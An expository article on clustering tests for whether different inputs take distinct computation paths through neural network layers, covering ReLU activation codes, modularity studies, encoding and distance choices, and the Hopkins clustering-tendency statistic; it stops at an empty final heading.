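# Clustering tests for distinct computation paths in neural network layers

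## What does it mean for inputs to take different paths through a network?

Clustering tests for computation paths are statistical methods for testing whether different inputs use different parts of a trained neural network. A network applies the same weights to every input, but many of its parts may contribute nothing for any one input. To test whether the contributing parts differ systematically between inputs, researchers run many inputs through the network, record a vector for each one at some layer, and check whether the vectors fall into groups.

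### Layers, units and activation vectors

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer consists of units, which many authors call neurons. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, give the usual definition. A unit receives the outputs x₁, …, xₙ of all the units in the previous layer and computes a weighted sum

s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

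where training has set the weights w and the bias b. It then outputs max(0, s). This last operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: it leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit with a positive output is active, and a unit with an output of zero is silent. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), a common design for images, the counterpart of a unit is a channel, the map of outputs that one small filter gives at every position in the image. Studies of CNNs often treat a whole channel as one unit.

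A layer's activation vector is the list of values its units output for one input. A layer of 512 units therefore maps each input to a point in 512-dimensional space. The on/off code is a binary vector that records which units were active, with 1 for each positive value and 0 for every other value. Both are encoding vectors, a term for any vector used to record how a layer handled an input. Gates and contributions can also serve as encoding vectors.

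Each unit in a ReLU network is either zero or active, and the boundary between these two modes is a flat surface in the space of the layer's inputs. The on/off code matters because, once the set of active units is fixed, the whole network is a linear function of its input. *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) therefore describes "path selection", meaning which units are active, as the network's only non-linearity. A computation path, or route, is the set of units and connections used to compute the output for a given input.

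In this weak sense, inputs take different paths almost automatically. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) points out that each linear piece of the function corresponds to a pattern of active units, so a network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ pieces. The geometry often allows far fewer. For a single layer of n units with n₀ inputs, Pascanu and colleagues derive a maximum of C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n₀), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. Ten units with two inputs can therefore produce at most 56 pieces, out of 1,024 conceivable patterns. In layers of realistic width, the number is still so large that two photographs may never share a pattern. A clustering test checks whether the paths fall into a few families, with many inputs on nearly the same path and few inputs between families.

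### Explicit and implicit routing

Some networks have their routes built in. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains several parallel subnetworks, called experts, each consisting of a subset of the network's units and the weights that join them. For each input, a router, or gate, computes a score for every expert, and the model runs only the expert or experts with the highest scores. The main attraction is efficiency. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) explains that the model can hold more parameters without more computation per input. Because this routing is explicit, anyone can see which experts ran, and no statistical test is needed to show that there are separate routes.

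An ordinary network, which the MoE literature calls dense, has no gate, so every weight is available for every input, and any routing is implicit in which units are inactive. *RouterInterp* (2026), a study of how MoE routers assign inputs, describes sparse MoE models as having enforced modularity and expresses the hope that studying them will yield tools for finding latent modularity in dense ones. Other researchers have tried to extract experts from trained dense networks.

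Silent units are common. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) reports that up to 50% of hidden units in deep ReLU networks output exactly zero, and that different input patterns activate different sets of units. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the share of silent units can be much higher. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) counted active units in the ReLU layers of T5-Base, a language model, and ViT-B/16, an image model whose original activation function they had replaced with ReLU. About half the units were active before training. After training, an average of 3.0% were active in T5-Base and 6.3% in ViT-B/16. Each of these layers has 3,072 units, so 3% is about 92 active units at a time.

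Different inputs use different units, rather than all relying on the same small group. Li and colleagues checked this in the first such layer of T5, a transformer, which processes text in small pieces called tokens. They recorded which units were active for 409,600 inputs, counting each token as one input. Every unit was active for at least some inputs, a few were active for about half, and around 93.5% were active for less than a tenth. This doesn't show that the inputs fall into groups, because each input might activate its own scattered set of units. When the same researchers trained the image model on entirely random labels, every layer still had fewer than 10% of its units active, and they tentatively attribute the sparsity to the dynamics of training rather than to structure in the data.

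Rossigneux and Haroun built something between the two kinds of routing. They divided a layer of 512 units into 4, 8 or 16 modules and, without a separate router, kept only the module with the largest total activity for each input, setting the others to zero. Two extra terms in the training objective push each input towards a single module and the inputs as a whole towards using all the modules. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy stayed within roughly one percentage point of the unmodified network, and classes of the same broad type shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. The two extra terms did not use the class labels, though the ordinary classification loss did.

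### A worked example: the absolute value

A network with one input x and one hidden layer of two units can compute the absolute value of x. One unit computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum.

| Input | Activation vector | On/off code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 0.01 | (0.01, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.01 |
| −0.01 | (0, 0.01) | (0, 1) | 0.01 |
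| −3 | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | 3 |

Positive inputs use one unit and negative inputs use the other, so there are two clear paths. Whether they are visible depends on what is recorded. The activation vectors for 0.01 and −0.01 are only about 0.014 apart, while those for 0.01 and 3, which share a path, are 2.99 apart. For inputs spread evenly between −3 and 3, the activation vectors form two line segments that meet at a corner, with no gap for an algorithm to find. The on/off codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ in every place, and every input except zero produces exactly one of them. However, the codes discard size, so 0.01 and 3 look the same.

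The two paths also rejoin immediately, at the sum. Any later layer would receive the value 3 for both 3 and −3, so it could not treat them differently. Pascanu and colleagues describe this as a general ability of ReLU layers to map several separate regions of input space to the same activations, after which all computation is common to those regions. Inputs that are far apart at one layer may therefore have the same activations at the next.

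### Clusters of inputs and clusters of units

The activations recorded from one layer can be arranged in a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The inputs form clusters if the rows fall into groups. The units form clusters if the columns fall into groups, or if the units group by their weights, which can be checked without the table. Neither means that each input cluster depends on its own units. That is a causal claim, and it implies that silencing a certain group of units would spoil the outputs for one cluster of inputs and leave the others much as they were.

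The causal claim can be false even when different inputs clearly correspond to different units. In a control experiment, Rossigneux and Haroun trained with the same routing objective but kept all modules active. The modules' activity still came to track the image classes, but the modules worked poorly alone because each had adapted to the presence of the others.

Most research under the heading of modularity concerns clusters of units. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turn a trained network into a graph. Each unit, or each channel in a CNN, is a node, and the strength of the link between two nodes is the absolute size of the weight between them (for channels, the summed absolute weights of the filter slice). A standard algorithm, spectral clustering, then divides the graph into clusters X₁, …, Xₖ, and a score called the normalised cut, or n-cut,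 measures how well separated they are:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ).

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave cluster Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total link strength of the units inside it. A low n-cut means the clusters are well separated.

Any uneven set of weights will give a somewhat low n-cut, so the score means little without a null model, a structureless alternative to compare it with. Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement, and recomputed the score. They did this 50 times for most networks. Six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions. A mid-sized CNN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, was reliably more clusterable than its shuffled versions only when training had included both dropout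 (silencing random units during training) and pruning (removing most of the weights).

The effect is real but not large, and the clusters are far from separate. In fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits with dropout and pruning, and divided into ten clusters, the average n-cut was 6.69, compared with 7.42 for the shuffled versions. Dividing by ten gives roughly the share of link strength that leaves its own cluster, which is 67% in the trained networks and 74% in the shuffled ones.

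None of this shows whether inputs form clusters, because the definition uses only the weights. In the absolute-value network, the two units have weights of 1 and −1 from the input and identical weights to the output. They are therefore interchangeable in a graph of absolute weights, and the method cannot separate them on that basis. Units can also form clusters when inputs do not. Filan and colleagues trained networks to add two digits, shown side by side, modulo 10. Relative to shuffled versions of themselves, these networks were more clusterable than networks trained on pairs of the same digit. The researchers proposed that this was because some units process the left digit and others the right. If so, the units form clusters even though every input uses all of them.

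Grouping units by activity instead of weights does not settle whether different inputs take different paths. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, linked units either by weight or by the squared correlation of their values before the ReLU. (For the absolute-value network those values are x and −x, whose squared correlation is 1, so its two units would count as maximally similar.) They then silenced each group of units and compared the fall in accuracy with that for 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. More groups than expected were important to accuracy, although the typical group often was not. They also measured specialisation, the degree to which a part of the network serves some inputs and not others. If the groups were routes for particular classes, silencing one should hurt some classes much more than others.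 In almost every condition, the damage was no more uneven across classes than it was for random groups. A single synthetic image could often excite a whole group strongly, which suggests that the units in a group respond to related features of the input. Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, combined the two lines of work and concluded that image classifiers up to ImageNet scale are often both highly clusterable and locally specialised. Hod and colleagues' evidence indicates that this specialisation is mostly for features and not for classes of input.

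Researchers also disagree about which units belong together. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 249 usable small networks on handwritten digits and grouped the units in eight ways. Some groupings used "upstream" measures, based on how units respond to inputs, and others used "downstream" measures, based on how units affect the output. Groupings agreed well within each family but hardly at all between the two. Dropout raised the modularity scores sharply, but Lange and colleagues attribute this to units becoming near-copies of one another, which has little to do with the ordinary idea of a module.

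### Routes visible in the architecture

When a network's branches specialise, the separate paths are visible without clustering. The first two layers of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, are split into two branches that exchange no information until they rejoin. Its designers did this to spread the work over two processors. After training, one branch contained black-and-white edge detectors and the other contained detectors of slowly varying colour. *Branch Specialization* (2021) reports that the same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, use other architectures or train on another collection of photographs. In one layer of a later classifier, InceptionV1, all 30 curve-related units are in a branch that holds 96 of the layer's 480 units. The article gives a probability below 1 in 10²⁰ of this happening by chance. That branch also uses larger filters than its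 neighbours, which may partly explain the result.

The article finds hints of the same structure in layers without branches, where the main pattern in the weights between the first two convolutional layers separates colour from black and white. But every image passes through every branch. The branches divide kinds of feature, so even in a branched network it remains open whether the inputs fall into groups.

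### The procedure

To test whether inputs form clusters, a researcher first chooses an encoding, and the absolute-value network shows that this choice can decide the result. The researcher then tests for clustering tendency, which is whether the set of vectors has any group structure. This test has to come before any grouping algorithm, because many such algorithms return groups even from structureless data. If the test finds structure, the researcher runs a clustering algorithm and may follow each input's cluster labels from layer to layer. Finally, the researcher checks what the clusters mean by comparing them with known properties of the inputs and by intervening on the units. In the absolute-value network, for example, silencing the unit that computes ReLU(x) changes the output to zero for every positive input and doesn't change it for any negative input.

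## Which vectors can record the path an input takes?

The simplest encodings record how each unit in a layer responded during one forward pass of the input. Others also use those units' outgoing weights, or work backwards from the output to find the units that affected it most. These are closer to the idea of a computation path, but more of their structure may come from how they are calculated rather than from the inputs.

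### Activations and channel averages

A layer's activation vector is a = max(0, Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, and W and b hold the weights and biases of its units. The vector records how strongly each unit responded but replaces negative sums with 0, so sums of −0.1 and −50 become identical. Researchers who want to keep that difference can record the sums before the ReLU instead. Activations also leave out the layer's outgoing weights, so a unit with a large output counts heavily even if its outgoing weights are close to zero.

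In a convolutional layer with 512 channels and a 14 × 14 grid of positions, each input has 100,352 activations. The usual remedy is to average each channel over its positions:

āc = (1/P) Σₚ Ac,ₚ,

where Ac,ₚ is the output of channel c at position p and P is the number of positions. This leaves 512 numbers.

Averaging each channel over positions can hide groups. If a channel is active over the left half of some images and the right half of others, the full maps form two distant groups, but the averages are identical. Averaging can also create groups. For example, suppose a layer has two channels and 100 positions. Each image of type A gives channel 1 the value 1 at one random position and leaves everything else at 0, and each image of type B does the same with channel 2. In the full vectors, any two images that differ in type or position are √2 apart, so the types don't form groups. The averages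 are (0.01, 0) for every image of type A and (0, 0.01) for every image of type B, so they form two clusters, each a single point.

Groups of this kind may still be valid. A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, so it is reasonable to count its use anywhere in the image as the same path. But a strong response in one spot and a weak response everywhere can give the same average, and an object that fills more of the image can raise many averages at once, so inputs may group by object size. Taking the maximum over positions solves the first problem. Recording the channels at a single fixed position avoids pooling, but the result then depends on what the image contains there.

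### On/off codes and the regions they label

The on/off code (cᵢ = 1 if aᵢ > 0, otherwise 0) keeps exactly the information that determines which linear function the network applies. Let Dₗ be a matrix with the code of layer l on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A ReLU network with L layers of weights and no biases then computes

f(x) = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} … D₁ W₁ x.

If two inputs have the same codes in every layer, the network multiplies both by the same product of matrices and adds the same constant from the biases. The inputs that share a code occupy a flat-sided region called a polytope. On the polytope view, these regions are the natural units for describing a network. A code that covers several layers describes a path, because it lists which units passed a signal on at each step. The codes of adjacent polytopes differ in a single unit, so the network usually treats their inputs similarly,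 and an analyst can look for families of similar codes instead of studying each region separately.

The difficulty is that nearly every input may have its own code. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) measured this with a redundancy ratio, (n − m)/n, where n inputs fall into m regions. A ratio of 0 means that no two inputs share a region. The ratio was close to 0 in almost every trained network the researchers examined. It was also close to 0 in an untrained network given MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, so unique codes don't show that a network has learned anything. When the researchers fed random points to networks trained on MNIST, the ratio exceeded 0.8. They suggest that training shrinks the regions around the data and leaves distant regions mostly unchanged.

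With almost every code unique, any groups must lie in the distances between codes. He and colleagues tested whether codes from the same class are close together, using three simple methods:

- K-means divides the codes into a chosen number of clusters, here the number of classes. The researchers used the class labels only afterwards, to name the clusters and score them.
- K-nearest neighbours gives each code the most common label among the labelled codes closest to it.
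- Logistic regression learns a weight for each place in the code and combines them into a score for each class.

For five convolutional networks trained on MNIST, k-nearest neighbours recovered between 98.6% and 99.5% of the labels. K-means recovered more than 98% in four of the networks but only 69.9% in the fifth, a DenseNet, where each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers. In simpler networks with one wide hidden layer, k-means reached around 70% on MNIST, while k-nearest neighbours and logistic regression passed 90%. In networks with five hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, k-nearest neighbours and logistic regression reached around 50%, similar to the networks' own accuracy.

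This is good evidence that codes carry information about class, but much weaker evidence for separate paths. He and colleagues told k-means how many groups to find, and the other two methods can succeed even without gaps between the classes. Images of the same digit also have similar raw pixels, so some of the similarity between their codes was already present in the input.

In networks with five hidden layers of 40 units, trained on CIFAR-10, nearly every input had its own code in the first layer, and those codes predicted class relatively poorly. In later layers, more inputs shared codes, and the codes predicted class better. The last hidden layer's codes alone predicted class about as well as codes for the whole network, which combine the codes from all the hidden layers.

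Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks*, kept exact codes but did not require inputs in the same group to have matching codes in every layer. They drew a graph with a node for each code that occurs in each layer, and an edge between two codes in consecutive layers whenever some input produces both. Each input traces a path through this graph. Their algorithm first groups inputs by their codes in the last hidden layer. If a group contains inputs with different predicted labels, the algorithm tries splitting it by the codes in the layer before, and keeps the split if it makes the labels in each group more uniform.

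On MNIST, the groups from three small networks averaged only three to five inputs, although the largest held up to 2,000. Most misclassified digits were alone in their groups. The large groups show that some inputs share exact codes, at least in narrow layers of 8 to 32 units. But the algorithm uses the network's predictions to decide where to split, so the agreement between groups and labels is not independent evidence of structure.

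On/off codes also suit transformers less well. Many transformers rescale each layer's input vector, which can switch units on or off and move the input into another polytope if the layer has biases. Without biases, the code stays the same, because multiplying an input by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any weighted sum. Many transformers also use smooth activation functions, which have no sharp boundary between on and off, so the code needs values between 0 and 1 rather than binary ones.

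### Competing units and competing pathways

Some networks make their units compete, and the list of winners records the path an input takes. In a local winner-take-all layer, the units form small blocks. The unit with the largest value in each block keeps that value, and the rest output zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several candidate values. In both cases, the list records which alternative won but not by how much. Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues studied such networks in 2014. According to Chang and Chen (2017) in *Deep Competitive Pathway Networks*, Srivastava's group argued that ReLU networks, like maxout and winner-take-all networks, can encode information in the pattern of active subnetworks, and examined this pattern across many filters in the same layer.

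Chang and Chen followed a single feature map (the output of one channel) through many layers. Their network, CoPaNet, is a stack of units that each contain K parallel pathways:

xₗ₊₁ = maxₖ (xₗ + hₗᵏ(xₗ)).

Here xₗ is the input to unit l and hₗᵏ is the small stack of layers on pathway k. Each pathway adds its result to a copy of the input, and the maximum then selects between the pathways. With two pathways and three units, the maximum might select pathway 1, then 1 again, then 2. The final value is the original input plus the contributions from those three selections, so the sequence of selected pathways gives the route.

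After training a version with two pathways on CIFAR-10, Chang and Chen calculated how often each class preferred each pathway in the last 18 units. In one feature map, the animal classes had similar routes and the vehicle classes had different ones. In another, airplanes followed routes like those of birds, which suggests a feature related to flying. They picked four feature maps by hand out of 180, so the results don't show how common such patterns are. They also compared class preferences rather than single images, and a class could prefer one pathway on average even if its images varied continuously.

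### Weights multiplied by activations

To record how much each connection carries, one can multiply every activation by the weights that leave its unit. If W is the weight matrix of the next layer and diag(a) has the activations on its diagonal, then

N = W diag(a), so that Nᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼaⱼ.

Each row of N lists the contributions to one unit in the next layer, and the row's sum is that unit's weighted sum before the bias. For example, if two units have activations 10 and 1, and their weights to a unit in the next layer are 0 and 3, their contributions are 0 and 3. The first unit dominates the activation vector, but only the second adds to the weighted sum.

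N has one entry per connection, which for two layers of 512 units makes 262,144 numbers per input. Yet it contains no information about the input that the activations lack, because the weights are fixed. The squared Euclidean distance between the matrices for inputs x and y is

Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖² (aⱼ(x) − aⱼ(y))²,

where ‖wⱼ‖ is the length of the list of weights leaving unit j. Clustering N with this distance is therefore the same as multiplying each activation by the size of its outgoing weights and clustering the result.

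Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, did not compare these matrices directly. They marked each connection as significant or not, and then calculated, for each class, the share of inputs for which each connection was significant. To compare two classes with shares p and q for a connection, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are:

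p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

They use the separation between classes as a proxy for robustness, meaning how well a network performs on images unlike its training data. The results for InceptionV3, an image classifier, show how much the choice of encoding matters. Higher numbers mean greater separation, but numbers in different columns can't be compared.

| Training of InceptionV3 | Significant connections (KL) | Average contributions (KL) | Activations (energy distance) |
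|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0081 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 13.6 |
| Random labels | 0.0115 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 29.6 |
| True labels | 0.3650 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 15.7 |

Energy distance measures the gap between two clouds of points using the Euclidean distances between the points. With activations, the network that had memorised random labels separated the classes most. Only the significant connections separated the classes clearly after ordinary training but not after memorisation. Multiplying by the weights can't explain this on its own, because the average contributions also include the weights and barely separated the classes. The decisive step seems to be marking each connection as significant or not.

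As printed, the rule for that conversion counts a connection as significant if |Nᵢⱼ| > n Σₖ Nᵢₖ, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. Every connection into a unit passes this test if the contributions to that unit add up to a negative number. If the total is positive, a connection passes only if its magnitude is more than n times the total, which requires most of the contributions to cancel out. Taken literally, the rule mainly records which units in the next layer receive a negative total, which is close to an on/off code for that layer.

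The main measurements also come from the last layer, where the units are the class scores, so an accurate classifier should separate the classes there. The effect is smaller but still present one layer earlier. In a small version of AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, separation in that layer was 0.123 after normal training, compared with 0.021 before training and 0.018 with random labels.

Separation fell on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, toys and other stylised versions of ImageNet classes. It fell from 0.365 to 0.064 in InceptionV3 and by roughly two-thirds or more in two other architectures, which fits the proposed link with robustness. Khaitan and Banerjee also expected inputs of the same class to use more consistent connections after training, and they describe the variation within classes (entropy) as falling. But their ImageNet table shows it rising in all three architectures, including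 from 0.043 to 0.299 in InceptionV3.

### Gates and critical neurons

Other methods look for the units that matter for the network's output on one particular input. Yulong Wang and colleagues proposed critical data routing paths in 2018. Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, describe such a path as a group of critical neurons and their connections, which Wang and colleagues find with a pruning objective. With a gate on each channel, an objective of this kind has the form

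minimise d(f(x), f(x; λ)) + γ Σ λc, with every λc ≥ 0.

The weights stay fixed, and each channel's output is multiplied by its gate λc. The first term penalises any change in the network's output, the second pushes the gates towards zero, and γ sets the balance between them. The gates that remain above zero form the encoding. They mark channels that are together enough to reproduce the output, and leave out those the network doesn't need, even strongly active ones. The method requires a separate optimisation for every input. Several sets of gates may also reproduce the output equally well, so two similar inputs could receive different encodings.

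Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, calculate importance with layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the network's score for the predicted class, g(x), and passes it back one layer at a time. In its simplest form, each unit's relevance is divided among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions, wᵢⱼaⱼ. The relevances in every layer then add up to g(x). For each layer, they select the units with the largest positive relevance until their sum exceeds α · g(x). If g(x) is 10 and the relevances are 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1, then α = 0.7 selects the first two units and α = 0.9 selects the first three. The encoding is a binary vector with a 1 for each selected unit in the network. Unlike the on/off code, it omits active units that contributed little to the prediction or counted against it.

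The researchers compared inputs using Jaccard similarity, the number of units selected for both inputs divided by the number selected for at least one. In a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9, about 18% of units were selected, and the average similarity was 67% for images of the same class and 32% for images of different classes. If α is too high, the encoding barely distinguishes between classes. With α = 1, a VGG16 trained on ten ImageNet classes had 98.8% of its units selected, and the average similarity was 99.9% within classes and 97.9% between them.

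Some of the gap between classes comes from how relevance is computed. The calculation starts from the score of the predicted class, so two inputs with almost identical activations can receive different critical units if their predictions differ. Comparisons within a class avoid this problem. Xie and colleagues used k-means to divide each class into clusters. With four clusters per class in a small network trained on MNIST, similarity was 0.71 within clusters and 0.38 between clusters of the same class, about as low as the 0.39 between different classes. They conclude that inputs of the same class can follow different decision logic.

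However, k-means forms groups even in structureless data, so some increase in similarity within clusters is expected. The clusters may also have been very uneven in size. Average similarity across the whole class was 0.63. If these averages count every pair of inputs equally, about three-quarters of same-class pairs must share a cluster, which is possible only if one cluster holds most of the class. This would fit one main route with some unusual inputs better than four distinct routes. For the VGG16 trained on ImageNet classes, similarity was no higher within clusters than across the whole class.

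None of these similarities shows that the selected units carry the decisive information. Checking that requires an intervention. For transformers, encodings can also be built from the features in a circuit, which is a set of internal components that together perform a task.

### Pathways from pixels to feature maps

Lyu and colleagues instead trace every pixel forwards through VGG-16. They rotate each trained filter by 180 degrees, add 1 to its weights, and use it to spread the pixel's value over a patch of each feature map in the next layer. They set the spread value to zero wherever the ReLU or pooling blocked the signal when the network processed the image. They can also remove feature maps that matter little for classification. Repeating this through the network gives each pixel a strength in every feature map.

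For each feature map, the final encoding records the share of the image's pixels that have one of their strongest pathways in that map. This gives 5,696 numbers across 13 convolutional and five pooling layers. The encoding discards where those pixels are and how strong their pathways were. Because of the added 1, the strengths also don't add up to the feature map's actual value, unlike relevances, which add up to the class score.

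An analysis of variance on six CIFAR-10 images from each of ten classes found a significant difference between classes (F = 2.98, against a threshold of 2.08). This test compares class averages, which can differ even when the classes overlap heavily, and 60 images are few for vectors of this length. A separate experiment suggests that the encoding doesn't just repeat the network's prediction. Lyu and colleagues altered 400 images slightly so that the network would assign them to a different class. In this encoding, the altered images were further from real images of that class than the unaltered originals were.

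### Matching the distance to the encoding

Clustering depends on distances between vectors, and the suitable distance measure depends on the encoding. For binary codes, the natural choice is Hamming distance, the number of places in which two codes differ. It equals the squared Euclidean distance between them, so methods based on Euclidean distance, such as k-means, are also reasonable.

Hamming distance can mislead when few units are active, because it counts shared zeros as agreement. In the T5 layer described earlier, about 92 of 3,072 units are active at a time. Two inputs with no active units in common would differ in about 184 places and agree in the other 94% or so. Jaccard similarity ignores places where both codes are zero, so it would be 0 for these inputs. It is usually more informative for sparse codes and sets of critical units.

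For real-valued encodings, the main choice is between Euclidean distance, which counts differences in overall size, and cosine similarity, which compares only direction:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, but the Euclidean distance between them is 2.24. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a lower cosine similarity, 0.8, but are only 1.41 apart. The choice of measure therefore determines which pair is closer. Cosine similarity makes sense if a stronger response along the same units counts as the same path, and Euclidean distance makes sense if strength matters. A few units with large outputs can dominate Euclidean distance, so researchers often rescale each unit first.

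Joining several layers into one vector raises a similar problem. A layer with 4,096 units contributes 64 times as many positions to a plain Hamming distance as a layer with 64 units, so it can dominate the distance. Xie and colleagues avoid this by calculating the Jaccard similarity for each layer and then averaging, which gives every layer the same weight.

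## How does a clustering-tendency test work?

A clustering-tendency test compares a set of points, here the encoding vectors of many inputs, with a null model that defines "no structure". Different tests use different null models, so the same data can show structure under one test but not another.

K-means cannot replace this test because it always produces k groups, whether or not the data contains real ones. It places k centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. *To Cluster, or Not to Cluster* (Adolfsson, Ackerman and Brownstein, 2018) gives the example of data from a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which k-means splits whenever k is 2 or more. This is sometimes harmless, for instance when a company only wants to divide its customers into manageable segments, but a claim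 that a network has separate routes needs evidence that the groups exist.

A high-quality split does not show that the data has separate groups. If points lie evenly along a line, k-means with k = 2 cuts the line in the middle and reduces the total squared distance to the centres by 75%, although there is no gap at the cut. *Mining the Workload of Real Grid Computing Systems* (Guazzone, 2014) therefore distinguishes assessing clustering tendency before running the algorithm from validating the clusters afterwards.

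### The Hopkins statistic

Hopkins and Skellam introduced their statistic in 1954 to study how plants are spaced. Its null hypothesis is spatial randomness, meaning that the points lie at independent, uniformly random positions in some region. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose m of the n data points at random.
2. Draw m new points uniformly from the region. In practice this is usually a box that runs from the smallest to the largest value of each coordinate.
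3. For each chosen data point, measure the distance w to the nearest other data point.
4. For each new point, measure the distance u to the nearest data point.
5. Calculate H = Σu / (Σu + Σw).

If the data are uniformly random, a new point is about as far from its nearest neighbour as a data point is, and H is close to 0.5. If the data form tight groups, data points are close to their neighbours but most new points land far from any data point, so H approaches 1. Evenly spaced data, such as a grid, give values below 0.5 because new points land in the gaps, where they are usually closer to a data point than the data points are to each other.

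For example, suppose m = 3 in two dimensions, with u = 0.30, 0.40 and 0.20 and w = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05. The u values sum to 0.90 and the w values sum to 0.20, so H = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20) = 0.82.

Another version of the statistic raises each distance to the power of the number of dimensions, D, before adding. With D = 2, the sums become 0.29 and 0.015, and H = 0.29 / 0.305 = 0.95. *Will the Real Hopkins Statistic Please Stand Up?* (Wright, 2022) applied this version to three maps, averaging over 100 random samples for each. The centres of 42 cells in insect tissue, spaced almost as far apart as possible, gave 0.21. A plot of 65 pine saplings gave 0.48, and 62 redwood seedlings, which grow in clumps, gave 0.79.

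### The exponent and the null distribution

Only the version with the exponent has a simple null distribution. Suppose that data points lie at random with an average density of λ per unit of volume. A ball of radius r has volume c·rᴰ, where c is a constant, and the number of data points inside it follows a Poisson distribution with mean λc·rᴰ. The nearest neighbour is further away than r exactly when the ball is empty, so

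P(distance > r) = exp(−λc·rᴰ).

The distance raised to the power D therefore has an exponential distribution, with the same rate for u as for w. The sum of m independent exponential variables has a gamma distribution, and one such sum divided by the total of two has a Beta(m, m) distribution:

Σuᴰ / (Σuᴰ + Σwᴰ) ~ Beta(m, m).

This distribution is symmetrical around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1 / (2√(2m + 1)), which is about 0.11 for m = 10 and 0.035 for m = 100. The derivation assumes that the 2m distances are independent, so the sample must be small enough that the chosen points rarely share neighbours. Wright repeats the usual advice to have more than 100 data points and sample at most 10% of them. The derivation also ignores the edges of the region, where some neighbours are missing. In Wright's simulations with five dimensions, edge effects made extreme values of H more common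 than the Beta distribution predicts. Joining opposite edges of the box, so that a point near one side could have a neighbour near the other, removed most of the discrepancy.

The confidence level of a fixed cut-off for H depends on the sample size m, so the rule in many articles that H > 0.75 is evidence of clusters at "90% confidence" cannot be right for every m. For structureless data, H follows a Beta(m, m) distribution and exceeds 0.75 about 10% of the time for m = 3, 0.9% for m = 10 and practically never for m = 100. To keep false positives at 5%, the cut-off should be about 0.68 for m = 10 and 0.56 for m = 100.

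The plain version, without the exponent, follows Beta(m, m) only in one dimension. Wright traces the confusion to a 1976 article whose symbols stood for squared distances, which later authors apparently read as ordinary distances. The mistake then spread into software. In his simulation of 100 uniform points in three dimensions, the version with the exponent closely matched Beta(10, 10), while the plain version was far off. Plain distances vary less than their powers do, so plain H stays closer to 0.5, and a researcher who compares it with Beta(m, m) will miss structure. On social statistics for 47 Swiss provinces, the plain version gave a significant result in 25% of runs and the version with the exponent in 94%.

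The plain version remains in use. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, calculated it for 15 sets of test questions for language models, after converting each question into a vector. They repeated each calculation 1,000 times. The averages ranged from 0.61 to 0.90, with standard errors of at most 0.0017, and they took every average as evidence of clusters because it exceeded 0.5. The standard errors only measure the effect of choosing different sample points, not how far from 0.5 a structureless set of the same size and dimension would fall. A researcher can measure that by generating many such sets and calculating plain H for each, which gives a valid comparison without the Beta distribution.

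Both versions become hard to interpret in the dimensions typical of network layers. Suppose every u is 1% longer than every w in a space with 512 dimensions. Plain H is then 0.502, which suggests random data. With the exponent, the 1% difference becomes a factor of about 163, and H is 0.994. In *Feature Space Topology Control via Hopkins Loss*, Vaaras and Airaksinen (2025) tested plain H with five distance measures on simulated data with 2 to 512 dimensions. Only the Chebyshev distance, the largest difference in any single coordinate, kept H in the expected ranges for evenly spaced, random and clustered data at every dimension tested. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

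### Which end of the scale means clusters?

Some authors, including Adolfsson and colleagues, put the data distances in the numerator. This turns H into 1 − H, so values near 0 mean clusters. *Frugal Machine Learning* (2021) likewise reports 0.032 as strong evidence of structure. Under the convention used here, 0.032 would mean the points are spaced almost like a grid.

In other papers, the formula and its interpretation disagree. *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (2020) and *Actionable Insights on Philadelphia Crime Hot-Spots* (2023) both put the data distances in the numerator, yet describe values near 1 as clustered. A reported H is therefore usable only if the article makes clear how its software calculated it. Comparing the value for the real data with one for obviously clustered test data shows whether high or low values indicate clustering.

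### What a high H establishes

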